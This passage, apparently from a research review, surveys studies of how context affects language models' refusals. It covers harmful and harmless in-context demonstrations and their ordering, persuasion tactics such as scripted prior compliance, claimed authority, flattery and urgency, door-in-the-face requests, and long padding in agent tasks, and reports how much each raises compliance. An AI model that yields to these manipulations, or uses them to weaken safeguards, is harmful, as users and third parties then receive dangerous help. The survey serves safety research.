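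Li and colleagues copied the activations at the end of a long record of coin tosses into a short record, and the model's conclusion from the short record remained as easy to overturn as before. A vector may therefore encode which task or persona the examples suggest, but not how much evidence there was for it. They interpret the result to mean that the model recovers the amount of evidence each time from the text still in its context.

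### Copying wrong answers in the late layers

Models might also follow examples by copying the answer from a similar earlier one, without inferring a persona. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in *Overthinking the Truth* using consistently wrong demonstrations, such as a list that labels vegetables as sports. After 40 wrong demonstrations, the accuracy of GPT-J, an early open model, was 28 percentage points lower than after 40 correct ones.

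The researchers then calculated which answer the model would have given if it had stopped after each layer. Correct and wrong demonstrations led to similar accuracy up to a certain layer, usually between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J, after which wrong demonstrations made the answers worse. Much of this decline came from attention heads in the later layers that attended to earlier examples of the same class and copied their labels. Removing five such heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations by an average of 38.9% over 14 datasets, while removing five random heads barely helped.

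Such copying could contribute to the persona curves. With more examples in the context, one is more likely to resemble the new statement, so a model that looked up the closest match would also improve. Bigelow and colleagues could distinguish the explanations by testing statements about a subject that none of the examples mention. Innocuous text such as the kitchen paragraph contains no answer to a harmful request for an attention head to copy, so if copying explained the whole persona effect, we would have no reason to expect the same effect from that paragraph.

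The main test case for this dispute is a puzzle about word sequences. Researchers arrange 16 unrelated nouns in a hidden grid or ring and give the model a long walk through it, where each word neighbours the one before. The model has to continue with a valid neighbour. Its activations come to mirror the hidden arrangement, so some researchers concluded that it infers the whole structure. Arditi replied in March 2026, in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, that copying is enough, because whatever followed a word earlier in the walk is always a valid neighbour. Removing the attention heads that do this copying made performance substantially worse.

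Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, fitted the S-shaped curve from *Belief Dynamics* to a version that mixed walks through a grid and a ring. They conclude that copying and inference operate together. When both arrangements used the same words in equal proportion, Llama-3.1-8B represented the two separately, which is hard to explain by copying alone. They also transferred late activations from a grid walk into a ring walk, and the model then favoured grid neighbours that the ring walk had never shown together. This second result is weaker evidence of inference, because the grid walk could have shown those pairs and the activations may have carried over a copied answer. The S-shaped curve alone is therefore not enough to determine how a model follows examples.

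### Beliefs that rise and fall through a story

The examples in a list all push the model in the same direction, unlike the sentences in ordinary text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and had it rate the story so far, after each sentence, from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The happiness rating dropped when he fell and recovered after the rescue.

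The researchers could also predict the ratings from the model's activations while it processed the story, before any question about emotions, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary narrative text therefore changes a model's internal state in ways that track the text's emotional content, and later sentences can reverse the changes made by earlier ones.

Steering towards one emotion also affected related ones. For example, steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. These side effects were generally larger between emotions that the model represented as similar. If personas are arranged in a similar way, a warm paragraph could affect traits that none of its words mention. But *Stories in Space* covers one small model and hand-picked concepts. It also measured how the model rated stories, and a model can rate a story as happy without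 becoming more likely to help with fraud.

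## Harmless exchanges placed before a harmful request

Dai and Patel's June 2026 study is closer to the fraud example than any experiment described so far, because it measures compliance with harmful requests. Adding harmless exchanges to the context lowered the compliance rate in two models, slightly raised it in a third and had no clear effect in a fourth. Most of these contexts also contained harmful exchanges, which makes the effect of the harmless ones alone harder to isolate.

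### Two kinds of demonstration

Dai and Patel placed up to 128 demonstrations before a harmful request and recorded whether the model refused. They used 1,404 requests and ran each one twice per condition. They tested four models, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of weights.

The assistant helps in every demonstration. The harmless demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, and mostly had nothing to do with safety. In the harmful ones, the assistant answers a request that it should have refused. Earlier research had established that harmful demonstrations can weaken refusals, but it was unclear whether models learn from them that the assistant answers everything or that it answers harmful requests in particular.

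Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses, which make different predictions about mixed contexts.

| Change to the context | If only the total number of demonstrations matters | If only the harmful ones matter | If both kinds matter, but differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 16 harmful demonstrations with 16 harmless ones | No change | Compliance falls | Compliance changes |
| Add 16 harmless demonstrations | Compliance rises | No change | Compliance rises or falls |

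Dai and Patel call the effect amplification when harmless demonstrations raise compliance and dilution when they lower it. If the total were all that mattered, even the kitchen conversation would weaken a refusal, because the assistant has already corrected the spelling and answered two questions about trains.

To test the first hypothesis, the researchers held the total number of demonstrations constant, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the share that were harmful. Compliance generally rose with that share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, so the total alone can't explain their behaviour. The result for GPT-OSS was less clear because both kinds of demonstration barely affected it. With one of the three sets of harmless demonstrations, its compliance did not differ reliably between mixtures at any total.

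### Harmless exchanges without harmful ones

With no demonstrations, the compliance rate was 33.8% in Llama, 22.4% in Gemma, 15.7% in OLMo and 10.3% in GPT-OSS. The results for mostly harmless contexts put rough limits on how much harmless exchanges alone would affect compliance.

The evidence is clearest for Llama. With 48 harmless and 16 harmful demonstrations, its compliance rate was 16–20% in three arrangements and about 23% in a separate experiment. All of these rates are well below 33.8%, even though a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful. The smallest drop, from 33.8% to 23%, is about 0.5 in log-odds. Using 64 harmless demonstrations alone should lower the rate further, because Llama complied less as the share of harmful demonstrations fell.

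For Gemma, the same mixture gave a rate of 22–32%, unless the harmful demonstrations came last. Harmless exchanges alone should give a lower rate, but it could be above or below the 22.4% rate without context. GPT-OSS stayed close to its low starting rate with every mixture.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, used long dialogues without any harmful demonstrations. They told seven models to play fictional characters, such as a vampire or a scheming queen, and talked with them for up to 102 rounds. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary requests for things like recipes and travel plans. The researchers then asked unsafe questions and compared the answers with those the same models gave in character without a preceding dialogue.

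The models refused more of the unsafe questions after either kind of dialogue. After the ordinary requests, they also refused fewer safe questions that sounded dangerous, so they had not simply become more reluctant to answer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude that the models drifted back towards their default assistant, which refused more unsafe questions than the characters did. This is good evidence that harmless exchanges can undo the effect of a role, but weaker evidence that they would make a model without a role stricter.

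Jordan (2026) tested more recent models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. One harmless exchange on the same subject as the request lowered compliance with requests for critical opinions but not with requests from public benchmarks.

### The size of dilution and amplification

To separate the two kinds of demonstration, Dai and Patel fitted this formula to each model's replies:

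log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ ln(N_h + 1) + β₂ ln(N_b + 1).

N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b the number of harmless ones. A negative β₂ means dilution, a positive one means amplification, and zero means harmless demonstrations make no difference. Because the formula uses logarithms, adding the first harmless demonstration has the same effect as going from 15 to 31. The contexts contained 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations and varying numbers of harmless ones, which gave about 42,000 replies per model.

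The last two columns below apply the formula to a context that gains 31 harmless demonstrations, for which ln(N_b + 1) rises by 3.47.

| Model | β₂ | Odds of compliance multiplied by | A rate of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 | 35% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | 0.96 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 | 53% |

The dilution in Gemma and Llama is substantial. The amplification in GPT-OSS is small and would raise the model's usual rate from 10.3% to about 11.4%. OLMo's coefficient is statistically compatible with zero, and its p-value of 0.11 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.026 to +0.003. If that interval is accurate, 31 harmless demonstrations would raise a rate of 50% to at most 50.2%.

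The kitchen conversation has only three harmless exchanges before the fraud request. If Gemma's coefficient also held without harmful demonstrations, they would lower a 10% compliance rate to about 8%, whichever paragraph the conversation began with.

### Why harmless exchanges might lower compliance

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless demonstrations lead Llama and Gemma to infer the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant, which refuses harmful requests. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' Bayesian account, since an ordinary exchange would be evidence for the persona that post-training made the default.

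The harmless demonstrations might instead weaken the influence of the harmful ones. A model that divides its attention among 64 examples may give each less weight than it would among 16. In that case, harmless demonstrations would cancel some of the damage from harmful ones but would have nothing to cancel in a context without harmful examples.

If harmless exchanges strengthen the default persona, using them alone should reduce compliance below its level with no context, whereas if they only weaken the effect of harmful examples, compliance should stay at that level. Llama's compliance fell from 33.8% to 16–23%, which supports the first explanation, although a long context of any kind might also lower compliance. The results for Gemma don't support one explanation over the other.

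Dai and Patel did not examine the models' activations, so they can't say what changes inside a model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) offers a little evidence from a related test, which placed a harmless exchange on the same topic before a harmful request. An internal refusal signal appeared for 89.5% of requests with the exchange and 93.0% without it, a slight change in the opposite direction from dilution.

### Does the wording of the harmless exchanges matter?

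The comparisons so far varied the number of harmless exchanges, but lexical priming concerns their words. Dai and Patel ran a more relevant check, testing whether their results depended on the source of the harmless demonstrations. They used general conversations from UltraChat and harmless requests that sound dangerous from a collection called OR-Bench.

They also had a model rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same general sentence structure. For example, a request for instructions on making a weapon became a request for instructions on building a PC. They shortened these exchanges to bring their length closer to that of the harmful demonstrations. The rewrites are therefore a reasonably well matched control.

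The trends were the same with all three sources. Whether the assistant had helped with something harmful made the difference. If related words mattered most, harmless questions that mention dangerous subjects should have acted more like harmful demonstrations than recipes or travel questions did. The result therefore counts against a strong effect of vocabulary, at least in contexts full of answered requests.

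Word choice could still have a weak effect on compliance. Dai and Patel compared the overall pattern across the three sources and did not estimate how much a particular set of words changes compliance. A conversation from UltraChat and a rewritten request differ in subject and style as well as vocabulary, so the sources are not matched controls for one another.

### Three stages of post-training

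The effect of harmless demonstrations can change during training. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, including refusals. The next stage is often preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the kinds that score highly more likely. OLMo's last stage relies on automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

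Most developers release only the finished model, but OLMo's developers also publish the versions from earlier stages of training. Dai and Patel repeated their experiment on each of these versions.

| OLMo-3.1-32B after | β₂ | After 31 harmless demonstrations, 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | 58% |
| Preference optimisation | −0.011 | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.012 | 49% |

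Dai and Patel found that, after supervised fine-tuning, harmless demonstrations made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. They could no longer detect this effect after preference optimisation, and it did not return after reinforcement learning. Judging by the published p-values, the coefficients for the first two stages differ by about ten standard errors, so the contrast between them does not depend on which result reached significance.

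Dai and Patel suggest that fine-tuning leaves a model's refusals tied to its general willingness to cooperate, so a record of helpful answers makes it more cooperative and less likely to refuse. Preference optimisation might separate the two because it can show the model both a refusal and a helpful answer to the same harmful request and favour the refusal. Training the model to imitate good conversations never shows it the wrong answer for comparison.

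But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the second version of OLMo has also had more training, on different data. Other developers' preference data may also have different effects. A stronger test would continue the fine-tuning with the same requests and for the same length as the preference optimisation, then compare the two models.

A model that becomes less sensitive to harmless demonstrations does not necessarily become safer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the related 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 models without any added context. In the branch trained to follow instructions, the share of unsafe answers rose from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8% in the final model on one set of requests, and from 3.0% to 3.9% on another. Preference optimisation raised the share on both sets,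 and reinforcement learning then lowered it on the second. The same training stage that protects a model from one influence in its context may therefore make it more willing to answer a harmful request presented without context. The two studies used models of different sizes and versions, so neither shows both effects in a single model.

Harmless exchanges can have a very different effect when developers train a model on them. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers further trained seven chat models on harmless data. Training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 resulting models in the main comparison, and the median rise in harmful compliance was 22 percentage points. Training on narrower tasks mostly changed compliance by only a few points.

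The contrast with Llama and Gemma may arise because demonstrations in the context don't change the weights that produce refusals. Further training can change those weights, and a collection of helpful answers contains few examples of refusal. Dilution in the context therefore doesn't show that training on the same exchanges would be safe.

### Where the harmful examples stand

Dai and Patel also varied the order of 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations. They put the harmful ones first, last or in the middle, alternated the two kinds, or shuffled them. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last, right before the request, and lowest when they came first or in the middle. Alternating and shuffled orders fell in between.

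This recency effect was large. Moving the harmful demonstrations from the beginning to the end raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. But in GPT-OSS, the order changed compliance by at most one or two points.

The effect of order was especially clear in Gemma when only 16 of the 64 demonstrations were harmful. Compliance was 51.1% when the harmful demonstrations came last and 22–32% in the other orders, compared with 22.4% for a request without context. When 48 were harmful, alternating them with harmless ones gave a slightly higher rate than putting them last (72.5% against 68.3%). With that many harmful demonstrations, alternation also leaves many of them near the request.

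Compliance was nearly the same whether the harmful demonstrations came in the middle of the context, with 16 harmless exchanges between them and the request, or at the start, with 32. The second group of 16 exchanges therefore added little protection.

The experiment can't show whether distance matters, because moving the harmful demonstrations away from the request always moved harmless ones next to it. The harmful demonstrations may have lost influence because they were farther from the request, or the harmless ones may have been more effective because they were close. Li and colleagues' coin-toss experiments showed a similar difference between new evidence and neutral text. Placing a neutral passage of the same length between the harmful demonstrations and the request would help separate the two explanations.

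If the recency effect also applies to innocuous words, the kitchen paragraph should have less influence at the start of the conversation than right before the fraud request. Dai and Patel's results make this plausible, but they moved whole blocks of answered requests, which are much stronger evidence about an assistant than a few words in a paragraph.

### Copying an opening phrase

In a further experiment, Dai and Patel added the same opening to every answer in the demonstrations. One version used the neutral "Answer:" and the other used a cheerful promise to help. They checked whether the model began its own reply the same way and whether it complied.

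Llama often copied the opening even when it refused. The neutral opening appeared in 86.9% of its refusals and the promise to help in 51.5%, so it could promise to help and then immediately refuse. Gemma used the promise in 52.1% of its compliant replies but in only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo also copied openings in some refusals, though less often than Llama.

A model can copy wording from its context without becoming more likely to comply. When a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, Llama copied the neutral opening in most of its replies but complied less often than it did without context. In Gemma, whatever leads to a refusal also seems to stop the model from following the format of earlier answers.

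Adding the promise to help also changed the compliance rate in three of the four models. Compared with the same kind of demonstrations without an added opening, it raised the rate by 9–16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo, lowered it by 19–23 in Gemma and made no difference in GPT-OSS. This is the closest that Dai and Patel come to testing a few innocuous words, since the phrase is harmless in itself.

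This is still quite different from the kitchen paragraph. The assistant wrote the phrase, repeated it in every demonstration and sometimes used it to introduce a harmful answer, which changes what the words imply. The comparison also lacked a control with a neutral opening such as "Answer:", which would show how much of the effect comes from the meaning of the promise. Dai and Patel suspect that the promise made Gemma more cautious or disrupted the way it normally complies, but they did not test either idea.

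The same friendly phrase made Llama and OLMo more compliant but Gemma less compliant, so these results don't support general claims about friendly words. Averaging over the three models would have hidden most of the effect.

### Repeated requests and a single judge

The p-values for dilution are about 10⁻¹²² for Llama and 10⁻¹⁷⁴ for Gemma. Dai and Patel's test treated all 42,000 replies as independent, but those replies come from only 1,404 requests, each used about 30 times. If harmless demonstrations affect some requests much more than others, 30 replies to one request provide less information than replies to 30 different requests, and the p-values will be too small.

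In the worst case, the 30 replies would provide no more information than one, and the standard errors would be about 5.5 times as large as the published ones. The dilution in Llama and Gemma and the amplification in OLMo after supervised fine-tuning would still be significant. The amplification in GPT-OSS is more tentative, because a standard error only 30% larger would make it nonsignificant.

Jordan avoided the problem by treating the request as the unit of analysis and resampling whole requests to calculate confidence intervals. In eight of the nine models, real differences between requests accounted for 74–95% of the variation in the main effect Jordan studied. Running the same requests more often would therefore have improved the estimates much less than adding new ones.

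The outcome measure is a more serious weakness. Dai and Patel relied on one automatic judge, WildGuard. They told it that the request was harmful and had it judge only whether the reply was a refusal, so harmless answers also counted as compliance. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used WildGuard to score refusal and harm separately in a small OLMo base model's replies to unsafe prompts. Of the replies that were not refusals, WildGuard labelled only 62% as harmful.

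That share also depended on how the reply began, ranging from almost none to 89% when the researchers fixed the reply's first words. Llama's copying shows that earlier text can change how a reply begins, so a prime could raise the measured compliance rate without giving users any more harmful information.

Jordan used two judges, neither from the company that made the model under test, and counted a reply as compliance only if both agreed that it delivered what the user had asked for. Rescoring the replies in Dai and Patel's study this way would show how much of the dilution and amplification comes from harmful answers and how much from replies that merely don't look like refusals.

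## An easier request made first

The harmless exchanges in Dai and Patel's experiments were mostly unrelated to the request that followed. An earlier exchange seems to have much more influence when it contains an easier version of that request. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models how to make regulated substances. The models complied 47% of the time when the request came alone, and 83% of the time after an exchange in which the assistant answered a similar but easier request. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. Meincke and colleagues class it under commitment, the tendency to act in line with what one has already said or done.

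### Seven principles of persuasion

Commitment is one of seven principles of persuasion in *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who co-authored the study. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control without it that was similar in length, tone and context. They tested both prompts with six substances from different pharmacological groups on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

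Persuasion raised the overall compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%. The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and significantly in 19.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | Control | With the principle | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request, already answered | 47% | 83% | 1.7 |
| Unity | The person asking is a relative | 23% | 45% | 1.0 |
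| Social proof | Other students commonly look into this | 57% | 76% | 0.9 |
| Authority | The person asking is a famous scientist | 25% | 35% | 0.5 |
| Liking | Praise for the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 0.4 |
| Scarcity | A countdown to a restart | 54% | 63% | 0.4 |
| Reciprocity | More effort by the user in sharing notes | 24% | 31% | 0.4 |

Commitment accounts for about a third of the overall increase. Without it, the average would have gone from about 34% to 46%.

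Liking is the more relevant principle for lexical priming, because its two prompts differ only in a few words. In the published example, the control mentions that the model has discussed such procedures before, and the other prompt thanks it for explaining them clearly. The compliment raised compliance by seven percentage points. With 9,000 conversations per condition, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers wrote only one pair of prompts for each principle, so the result is weak evidence about compliments in general, even though it is precise for those two sentences. The compliment also concerned the subject of the request and came directly before it, unlike the words in the kitchen paragraph.

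A few words can have a much larger effect in a particular case. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one of the requests 6% of the time when a stranger asked in an imagined scene, and 66% of the time when the user's sister did. This is one of 18 combinations of model and substance, so the average for unity is a better guide. The wording also identifies who is asking, which a model could treat as evidence.

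Compliance under the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57% for the same models and the same six substances, a larger difference than the increase from any of the persuasive prompts. Each control served its purpose of being neutral with respect to one principle, but wording that seemed neutral still had a large effect on compliance.

### Partial answers and the judge

Newer models often hedge, so Meincke and colleagues scored replies on three levels. A reply counted as no compliance if the model refused, as partial compliance if it named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities or temperatures, and as full compliance if it gave a substantive procedure with such details. Another model did the scoring, and its scores correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

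The raters checked a random sample of 70 conversations, according to Dolan's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026), a news report with interviews. With a sample of that size, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. Even a high correlation doesn't show that the judge agreed with the raters, because a consistently more lenient judge could still correlate well with them. If the judge was equally lenient in both conditions, the compliance rates would be too high, but the difference between them would change little.

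A larger problem is that the headline rates count partial answers. Dolan writes that the 35.3% covers conversations in which the models complied "in some capacity". A prime that turned refusals into vague outlines would raise this rate as much as one that turned them into complete instructions, though the second would be far more dangerous.

### Requests from the middle of the range

The researchers tested every candidate substance in a pilot and chose six for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it also makes the effect look large. If the earlier answered request added the same 1.7 to the log-odds of compliance with a request that a model grants 1% of the time, the rate would rise to about 5%, an increase of four percentage points instead of 36. The compliment would raise the rate from 1% to 1.5%.

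Meincke and Shapiro also did not choose their prompts at random. They told Dolan that newer models often resist when they detect a persuasion tactic, and that "compliance rates plummet", so they had to find subtler versions for these models. Jordan describes the study as preregistered, which protects the analysis from choices made after seeing the data, but the researchers had settled on their wordings before preregistering it. The experiment therefore shows that some persuasive wordings work on these models. A compliment from an ordinary user might have no effect or might lower compliance.

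### What the commitment control lacks

In the published example, the control condition for commitment is the final request on its own. The persuasive version adds an earlier exchange about chemistry, in which the user asks for the same kind of help and the assistant gives it. The presence of an earlier exchange, its topic, the kind of help requested, and the assistant's answer could each have raised the compliance rate. The earlier answer also provides a format to follow, and the earlier question may make the user look more like a student.

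Jordan calls this treatment "scripted prior compliance", meaning that the researchers supplied the first answer. It would matter whether a person had really agreed to the first request, but a model receives the same input from a scripted answer as from an identical one it wrote itself, apart from any hidden reasoning. "Commitment" can therefore only describe how the model responds to a certain kind of text in its context.

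Jordan also reports that GPT-5 mini went from 32.7% to 65.8%. The average over the three models went from 47% to 83%, so the other two must have averaged about 54% before and 92% after, and the effect was not confined to one unusually compliant model.

An extra exchange on the same subject is probably not enough to raise compliance. In Jordan's tests, answering a neutral factual question first made models less likely to comply with requests for critical opinions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3% in Claude Haiku 4.5, from 46.0% to 11.5% in GPT-5 mini and from 14.2% to 3.7% in Gemini 3 Flash. For requests from public benchmarks, which usually asked for something usable such as instructions or code, compliance changed by about 0, +5 and −3 percentage points, but the samples were too small to distinguish these changes from no effect.

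The factual question was on a similar subject to the final request, but it didn't ask the model to criticise anyone. In the commitment conversations, both requests asked how to make something. This suggests that it matters whether the two requests are of the same kind, but Jordan's opinion requests are too different from requests about regulated substances for this comparison to settle it.

### An unrelated first turn in the 2025 study

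An earlier study by the same group, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), contains something close to the missing control. It tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with two requests, one to insult the user and one about a restricted drug. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The model is now obsolete, but the researchers published the rates for every prompt, each based on 1,000 conversations.

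The control for commitment was again the request alone. For scarcity, both conditions included an earlier exchange in which the user asked for help with an unspecified task and mentioned how much time there was, and the assistant agreed to help.

| Before the final request | Insult | Restricted drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8% | 0.7% |
| An easier request of the same kind, answered | 100% | 100% |
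| A general offer to help, with unlimited time | 13.2% | 47.9% |
| A general offer to help, with 60 seconds | 85.1% | 77.0% |

For the drug request, an earlier exchange in which the assistant merely agreed to help raised compliance almost halfway from 0.7% to 100%. The reciprocity control, which also had an earlier exchange, reached 85.4%. Much of the apparent effect of commitment on this request might therefore come from having any friendly exchange first. The comparison is rough, because some of the introductions to the drug request mentioned chemistry, and the reciprocity control asked for a favour in return for help. For the insult, compliance in these two controls was 13.2% and 12.2%, both lower than with no earlier exchange, so the easier request must have had a more specific effect there.

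The last two rows of the table closely resemble the invented experiment with the kitchen and the records office. In the published insult conversations, the first messages differ only in the phrase about the time available, the assistant's reply is the same stored sentence, and the final request is identical. Changing that phrase raised the log-odds of an insult by 3.6. The rise for the drug request was 1.3.

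Even so, the deadline is an explicit claim of urgency about the help the user is about to ask for, rather than an incidental word, and only one short reply separates it from the request. Meincke and colleagues also tested only one wording of it. In their 2026 study, which presented the time pressure as one field in a block of data, scarcity raised compliance by only nine percentage points.

GPT-4o mini was extremely sensitive to neutral wording. In the control for liking, the user remarked on how impressive humans are compared with other animals and then politely introduced the drug question. The model complied in 99.9% of those conversations, which left almost no room for an increase. When the user complimented the model itself instead, compliance was 99.6%. The introduction shared by both versions had apparently removed the refusal, so the small difference between them does not show that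 liking had no effect on this request.

Larger models of the same period were less predictable. In a pilot with GPT-4o, 22 of 49 comparisons hit either a ceiling, where persuasion had no room to show an effect, or a floor, where the model never complied. In the remaining 54,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

### Human habits or a worked example

Meincke and colleagues don't claim to know why persuasion works on models, but the explanation they find most plausible starts with human text, in which people often defer to experts, return favours and follow through on what they have already agreed to. A model trained to predict such text would learn that a second "yes" tends to follow the first. Human feedback during post-training might then strengthen this tendency, because annotators reward replies that seem polite and cooperative. Reasoning before answering did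 not remove the effect, which they take as a sign that it comes from learned patterns rather than the model's deliberation.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if the prompt cites a survey in which people said it should, but that citing a survey of AIs has no effect. That fits this account well, but they gave no figures, and a model might simply treat other AIs as a poor source of advice.

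A simpler explanation for commitment in particular is that the model may treat the answered request as a demonstration, like the example exchanges in Dai and Patel's study, and continue the pattern. Both accounts predict that an easier request will raise compliance, so the 2026 result can't distinguish between them.

The opposite technique, called door-in-the-face, is a better test. Someone makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then asks for less. This works on people. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. It should also work on models if they reproduce human habits in general, but if they continue the pattern of the conversation, an earlier refusal should make another refusal more likely.

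Jordan found no general human-like effect. Compliance rose in four of nine models, fell in three and barely changed in two. Claude Opus 5's compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Meincke and colleagues had found human-like persuasion in three of the models, but none of those three showed a clear increase. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell by 16 percentage points, and the changes in GPT-5 mini (+5.2) and Gemini 3 Flash (−2.2) were compatible with chance.

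These results favour pattern continuation as the explanation for Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Opus 5, because a refusal made it more compliant. Jordan suggests that a model tries to stay consistent with the scope of its earlier refusal. A model that has declined to rank every airline objectively can still name one as its opinion without contradicting itself, but it would contradict itself by providing a smaller portion of something it had called dangerous. Jordan inferred this from the models' behaviour and did not examine their activations.

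### Experiments that could separate the causes

Jordan's study also shows how to build a better control. Each final request followed either its own larger version or the larger version of an unrelated request, and each larger request appeared equally often in both conditions. Meyer and Schvaneveldt used the same method when they shuffled their word pairs. Compliance was higher after the related larger request in all nine models, by 0.7 to 22.8 percentage points, so the relation between the two requests affects compliance even when the model refuses the first.

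The commitment experiment could use the same shuffle. Since the six substances come from different groups, researchers could place the easy request written for one substance before the final request about another. Every conversation would then contain an answered chemistry question, and only its relation to the final request would vary. Researchers could also add a condition with an unrelated harmless exchange to measure the effect of having any earlier turn. Jordan says the door-in-the-face study still lacks this condition.

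To test whether an earlier answer influences a model through commitment, researchers could keep the answer the same and change who gave it. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses this design with moral dilemmas. The researchers wrote a stance into the conversation and varied whether it seemed to come from the model, from the user or from a different AI. If the influence comes from consistency with the model's own conduct, it should be strongest when the answer is attributed to the model. If the answer serves only as a worked example, the source should matter much less.

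Testing the role of human feedback requires comparing a model across training stages, as Dai and Patel did with OLMo. If Meincke and colleagues are right, having answered an easier request should already make a model trained only to predict text more likely to comply with a harder one, and this effect should grow after training on human preferences. A base model rarely refuses, so the test at that stage would have to compare the probabilities it assigns to prewritten agreements and refusals of similar length.

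### Correct answers before an invented fact

A 2026 experiment posted on an online forum looked for a similar effect, but instead of harmful requests it used questions about places, drugs and other things that do not exist, which the models should have declined to answer. Following Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, it tested eight models under an instruction never to refuse. Putting three correctly answered factual questions first changed the share of correct refusals from 53.7% to 54.3%. The author calls this a clear null, but with 637 answers per condition the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about six. Three real geography questions before a question about an invented place raised the share to 72.2%. Real questions about drugs apparently had the opposite effect, with 42.2% correct refusals compared with 70.5% without them, but the 70.5%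 seems to cover legal and technical questions as well as medical ones. The two scoring methods also barely agreed on this part of the experiment (kappa 0.078, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The apparent harm in medicine therefore needs to be tested in a better experiment before anyone relies on it.

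## Long stretches of unrelated text

Refusals can also change when the context contains a very large amount of irrelevant text. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks together with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, roughly the length of two novels. With the padding, one model refused far more of the tasks and another refused far fewer. But in the main tests the padding came after the request, so the results are better evidence about the effect of length than about the effect of early words.

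### Harmful tasks for agents

The models acted as agents, working through each task in several steps and using tools such as a search engine. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark with 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. Its tools are simulated, so no one is harmed. Hadeliya and colleagues chose the easiest version of each task, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to use. They also ran harmless tasks for comparison.

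There were four kinds of padding: random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the task's category, and descriptions of other tasks that the agent had to ignore. Only the random tokens and the fiction were clearly innocuous. Some of the other tasks were harmful, and the passages for disinformation tasks included a text about propaganda.

The harm score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of a harmful task the agent completed, for example whether it used all the necessary tools in the right order. The refusal rate is the share of tasks that a second model labels as refused. An agent that tries a task and fails scores low on both measures, while one that refuses halfway counts as refusing but still gets credit for the steps it completed.

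### Opposite shifts in refusals

The main results come from random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Harm score | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell to a third | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell sharply after 50,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then rose near the context limit | Rose up to 50,000 tokens, then fell back | Fell by 10 percentage points |
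| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stayed low | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell. According to the abstract, it fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but according to the results section it halved, which would leave it at about 40%. These are falls of 3.6 and 1.8 in log-odds.

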